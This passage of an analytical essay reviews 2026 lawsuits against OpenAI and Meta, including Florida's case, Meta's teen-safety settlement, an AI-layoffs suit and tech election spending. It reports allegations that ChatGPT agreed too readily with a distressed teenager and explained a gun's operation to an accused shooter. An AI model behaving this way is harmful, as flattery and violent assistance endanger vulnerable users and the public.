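#### Safety as "core to our mission"

On its website, OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". Florida contrasts this with the history of the superalignment team, which OpenAI created to work out how to keep very capable AI from turning against people. Altman promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Citing a New Yorker investigation, the state alleges that it received 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI later dissolved the team. Jan Leike, who led it, wrote publicly in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat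 to shiny products".

Leike's statement is the best evidence here, since he was describing his own work under his own name. The computing figures would be more damaging if they are right, because a broken promise of 20% is much easier to prove in court than a false mission statement. OpenAI's records should show how much computing power the team received, if the case reaches the exchange of documents.

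#### The testing of GPT-4o

Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. Its main example is GPT-4o, the model that Raine used. The state says that OpenAI moved up the launch in spring 2024 to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week. It also says that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The team that checked for catastrophic risks later admitted that its work had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it".

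That admission makes the allegation of rushed testing fairly credible, but it is less clear that longer tests would have prevented the harms in the complaint. Catastrophic risks are a different problem from a chatbot that agrees too readily with a distressed teenager. Florida blames much of the harm on this tendency, known as sycophancy, but it also says OpenAI introduced the feature in 2025, so tests a year earlier could not have caught it, however long they took. Florida would have a stronger case if it showed that OpenAI also tested the later changes badly.

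OpenAI's reply to Gold focused on minors and did not address the testing of GPT-4o. Altman had defended the company's general approach at a TED conference in April 2025, saying it learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". The argument is reasonable, because release can reveal faults that no laboratory test would, but it depends on the stakes really being low and on users knowing they are part of the process.

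Florida has a similar difficulty with its claim that OpenAI hid the dangers. To show that the company knew of them, the state quotes a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI warned that its model might give "advice on committing crimes", but OpenAI published that report itself. The state can still argue that the warning never reached customers, since few of them read technical reports, but that argument is more about inadequate warnings than concealment.

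#### The Florida State University shooting

Florida's civil suit followed a criminal investigation. In April 2026, Uthmeier's prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University a year earlier. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). According to the complaint, Ikner asked when the student union was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract national attention. Minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun.

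OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible. It said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company argued similarly in October 2026 when it asked a federal court to dismiss three private lawsuits over the shooting. It also argued that ChatGPT is not legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Florida's design-defect count depends on ChatGPT being legally a product.

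The defence is convincing for any one of these answers, since a library or a search engine could have supplied most of them, but less so for the whole series. Unlike a search engine, which returns pages, ChatGPT was holding a conversation in which the same person allegedly asked about victims, crowds and guns. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to notice the pattern.

### Where Florida's case stands

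For the first months of the case, Florida and OpenAI disputed which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). To justify the move, the company cited Florida's argument that ChatGPT collects personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids. Florida replied that it was suing only under its own consumer law and had mentioned the federal act to show that the conduct was unfair.

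Mealey's reported on 10 September, in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), that the federal court had agreed it had no jurisdiction and returned the case to the state court. The ruling was a procedural win for Florida and did not decide whether OpenAI had collected children's data unlawfully. A company such as OpenAI generally breaks the federal law only if it has actual knowledge that it is dealing with a child. Florida infers this knowledge mainly from widespread news coverage of children using ChatGPT, which seems weak evidence.

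On 28 September, Uthmeier went much further than he had in June by asking for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it has more safety measures in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that third parties would have to provide these measures and that OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT to minors in the meantime.

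The June complaint supports the request about minors better than the one about new models. Much of the complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as its flagship long before September, and the deception claims are about advertising. A judge could order OpenAI to change its age checks or slogans without stopping its research. The request appears to be the latest step in the case, and no court has yet found any of Florida's safety allegations true.

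## Meta and Google: child safety, layoffs and election spending

New Mexico has persuaded a jury that Meta misled the public about children's safety, which Florida has yet to prove about OpenAI. In March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe found that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. They set a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). The jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements. It also agreed that the company had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the effects on children's mental health (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. In August, a judge ruled that the company had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million.

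Kerr's longest run of court stories in 2026 covers lawsuits over teenagers' use of Meta's apps. The lawsuits concern the design of social media, not AI models. The states suing Meta object to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "like" counts, which they say Meta built to keep teenagers on its apps. Their lawyers focus on what the company itself made partly because a federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post, as Ruwitch explained in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026).

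Many of these cases end before a judge or jury decides them. According to the longer index of Kerr's articles, she reported in May that Meta had reached a confidential settlement with a Kentucky school district, and in July that a Florida teenager had dropped his suit days before trial because of the strain. Meta said it had paid him nothing. But in March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jury awarded her $6 million, and Meta is appealing.

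### What Meta knew

Tennessee's trial against Meta opened in Nashville on 27 July. Tom Cartmell, a lawyer for the state, told the jury that Meta's researchers had repeatedly flagged compulsive use of Instagram by some teenagers, leading to eating disorders, depression and self-harm. He showed the jury a 2017 document in which product managers called notifications and infinite scroll "inherently at odds with well-being" and wanted Meta to warn the public. Cartmell said Meta never gave that warning, Novak Jones reported for Reuters.

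Kevin Huff, a lawyer for Meta, said such documents prove that Meta looks for problems so it can fix them. He said the company had developed tools to limit problematic use, and that protecting teenagers was a shared responsibility.

This is a fair reply to the charge that Meta didn't care. Punishing companies for studying their own products may also discourage others from doing so. But Huff's argument does not address the charge of concealment. Whether Meta deceived anyone depends on how its public statements compare with its research, and a company can search hard for problems and still play them down. The 2017 document weakens Meta's position on that point, although a few product managers do not necessarily speak for the whole company.

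A larger trial opened in Oakland on 18 August before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI. *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL* (Atkins, 2026) reported that she again planned to use an advisory jury. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing addictive apps and misleading the public about the risks. They and 25 other states also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent.

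Megan O'Neill, a California deputy attorney general, cited a 2016 internal email that gave "teen time spent" as the overall company goal for Instagram. She also cited a Meta study titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which found that people who start using the platforms earlier are more likely to stay and to bring in revenue.

Meta's goals may have changed since 2016. Instagram's top data scientist told the Tennessee jury that the company wants more "sessions" from teenagers, not more time, though he admitted that their time in the app had been rising, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. More visits are not obviously a healthier goal than more minutes, and notifications encourage both.

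In Oakland, Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that studies had not clearly linked teenagers' social media use to their well-being, the German broadcaster DW reported. That is in tension with Huff's description of a company that finds problems and fixes them. Both could be true if social media harms a minority of teenagers and the harm doesn't show up in an average, but then the average would be a poor reason to tell parents not to worry.

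### The testimony about Zuckerberg

The first witness in Oakland was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who worked at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team. In a 2021 Facebook post, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety. "Based on my experience at Meta, that is not an accurate statement," Béjar said, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

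The headline on Kerr's story that day, as reproduced in Bridgehead Communications' index, was stronger: "Zuckerberg lied about concern for child safety, Meta whistleblower testifies". The statement was a lie only if Zuckerberg knew it was false. Béjar had dealt with him dozens of times and argued that only Zuckerberg could have changed the company's priorities. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). His account is good evidence of who was responsible, but less direct evidence of what Zuckerberg believed when he wrote the post.

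Béjar also said that Meta's safety tools were "designed to fail" because teenagers had to switch them on. He compared this to having to turn on the airbag every time you get into a car. A week later, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it in public when few teenagers used it. TikTok's internal documents had described much the same problem with its own reminders.

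Meta had tried to stop Béjar from testifying, arguing that his opinions went beyond the scope of his work. Gonzalez Rogers called this a "'Hail Mary' attempt to eliminate a strong witness for the plaintiffs". On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer asked whether he had solved any of the risks he had worked on. Béjar said nobody had, and that his teams had been full of qualified people he respected. His answer helps Meta a little, because it suggests the problems were hard as well as neglected.

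He is a committed critic of Meta who left the company in 2021 and had already testified against it in other trials. Meta has since introduced Teen Accounts, which apply some protections automatically, so his complaint about optional tools applies better to its older products than to its current ones.

### The $18 billion settlement

The trial ended in its second week, when Meta agreed on 26 August to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for under-18s. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Tennessee joined the settlement, apparently before its own jury reached a verdict.

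News outlets and officials gave different totals because they counted different things. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). PPC Land (2026) added up the payment schedules in the main agreement and found a guaranteed minimum of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion. About $459 million of this settles separate complaints, unrelated to teenagers, that Facebook had shared users' private information.

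Meta denies the allegations and any liability, and the agreement states that it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The court did not find that Meta had lied, so the Oakland case is weaker evidence against the company's safety claims than the New Mexico verdict. But a court order now bars Meta from making "further false, misleading, or deceptive statements" about its safety features, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The word "further" reflects only the state's view that Meta had already made such statements.

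The main changes are on by default, and teenagers need a parent's permission to lift them:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined
- a block on both apps between midnight and 6am
- hidden counts of likes and reactions.

Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, offer a feed without algorithmic personalisation and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years.

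Meta (2026) announced these as "strict daily time limits teens can't turn off". That is accurate, but it leaves out that neither messages nor videos of at least 22 minutes count towards the two hours. Some teenagers will also escape the limits because Meta takes them for adults. The agreement allows outside age-checking tools to make this mistake with up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of younger teenagers. Meta's own tools may have higher error rates at first. Still, an auditor can check these numbers, which nobody could do with the company's earlier assurances.

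Meta will pay about $5 billion of the settlement money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and the larger companies agree to comparable payments, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The time limits would then also tighten to one hour per app, with a block from 10pm to 7am. Otherwise, Meta keeps the $5 billion and the time limits run for only five years. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said the framework's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead".

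The appeal to rivals is commercially convenient for Meta, which would otherwise be alone in locking teenagers out after two hours. It is also reasonable, because a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. Swift (2026) reported in *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* that all three rivals had still not said whether they would join two days after the deal.

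The settlement covers 48 states. Ortutay, Chan and Huamani report in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* that New Mexico had already won its own case, and that Florida's attorney general, whose office is also suing OpenAI, thought the deal was not tough enough. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, welcomed the settlement but told Gioino that it lacked his state's ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot conversations with minors. The children's advocacy group Fairplay objected that it relied too much on parents and on nudging teenagers to take breaks.

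Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". Meta had made a profit of about $16 billion in the previous quarter, while the maximum payment averages $1.8 billion a year. But Engstrom thought some of the design changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation. Individuals and school districts can also continue their thousands of separate lawsuits.

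### The layoffs lawsuit

In July, Kerr covered a Meta case that involved AI. Twenty-six employees sued the company on 13 July over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They allege that Meta used AI tools to choose whom to dismiss, and that the tools selected too many people with disabilities or on medical or family leave. The suit relies on federal laws such as the Family and Medical Leave Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*.

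The complaint describes keystroke monitoring, a system called Metamate, and dashboards that track employees' use of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The plaintiffs say these produced scores that penalised people who had taken leave, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. Many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on leave, according to a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs say Meta should have adjusted for this or reviewed each case separately.

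The mechanism is plausible, since someone on maternity leave uses no tokens and types nothing. Whether Meta used the scores this way is less clear. The twenty-six people suing are about 0.3% of those laid off, and they chose to sue, so their experience cannot show that the layoffs fell disproportionately on people on leave. To show that, the plaintiffs would need two figures that Meta has: the share of its workforce that was on leave and the share of laid-off employees who were on leave.

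Meta says that its workforce decisions are "made by people", as quoted in HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. This addresses the claim that software made the final choice, but not what information those people used. A manager who works down a list ranked by software still makes a decision, but the ranking may have largely determined it. If the scores counted leave against employees, the result could be unlawful even if every manager read the list carefully.

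Judge William Orrick denied the plaintiffs a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have halted the layoffs until the court could hear more evidence, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he left open the possibility of a longer injunction after the parties present evidence on the criteria and systems Meta used. That evidence matters more than the early ruling because workers who sue over AI usually struggle to prove how an employer used it, a problem Wiessner discusses in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. The court has not yet ruled on whether Meta discriminated against anyone.

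### Technology money in California

Meta and Google also spend money on the elections that decide who regulates them. Kerr covered this spending in California around the primary of 2 June 2026. According to the index's summaries of her stories, Google, Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen paid into super PACs. Super PACs are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The industry's money went to ballot measures and legislative races, especially competitive races with no incumbent.

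Two of the groups, Grow California and California Leads, did well in the legislative contests they targeted. Technology donors favoured Matt Mahan for governor, but he lost. Neither result is strong evidence of what the money achieved, because donors often back candidates who were likely to win anyway.

The most expensive argument was over a proposed one-time tax of 5% on Californians worth more than $1 billion. A health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, wanted the money for health care, education and food assistance, and its campaign gathered more than 1.6 million signatures. Supporters signalled they might accept 2% as part of a deal, but the deadline passed in June without one and the measure went on the November ballot. Kerr's stories on the tax date from June, so they don't cover the outcome.

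Brin, his Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel were among those who put millions into opposing the tax. Brin and Larsen argued that it could drive wealth out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a national tax instead, arguing that wealth can easily move between states. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, rejected the idea that billionaires would flee. Some large unions and medical organisations also opposed the measure.

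Campaign filings show who gave money, how much, when and to which committee, but not why. A donor to a committee against the billionaire tax wants the measure to fail, but the reason is harder to establish. Somebody worth $100 billion would owe about $5 billion, so self-interest alone could explain a donation of many millions. The same donor may also believe that the tax would damage California. Silicon Valley donors also funded measures to limit future state taxes and retroactive taxation, which suggests that they were worried about more than one bill.

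AI regulation is a more likely motive than the tax for Google and Meta themselves, because the tax would fall on individuals, not companies. Kerr describes an industry seeking influence over both AI policy and tax. But a donation to a group that supports many candidates doesn't show which law the donor had in mind. The candidates' positions on AI bills would be better evidence, particularly if a group consistently supported one side.

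Kerr presents a Democratic congressional primary in Colorado as part of a split among technology donors over AI regulation. Groups supported by Larsen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt gave more than $2 million in support to Manny Rutinel, a progressive. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also contributed. Filings list a donor's employer, but an employee's donation does not show what the company wants. The filings also do not show the original source of "dark money", which comes through groups that do not have to name their donors.
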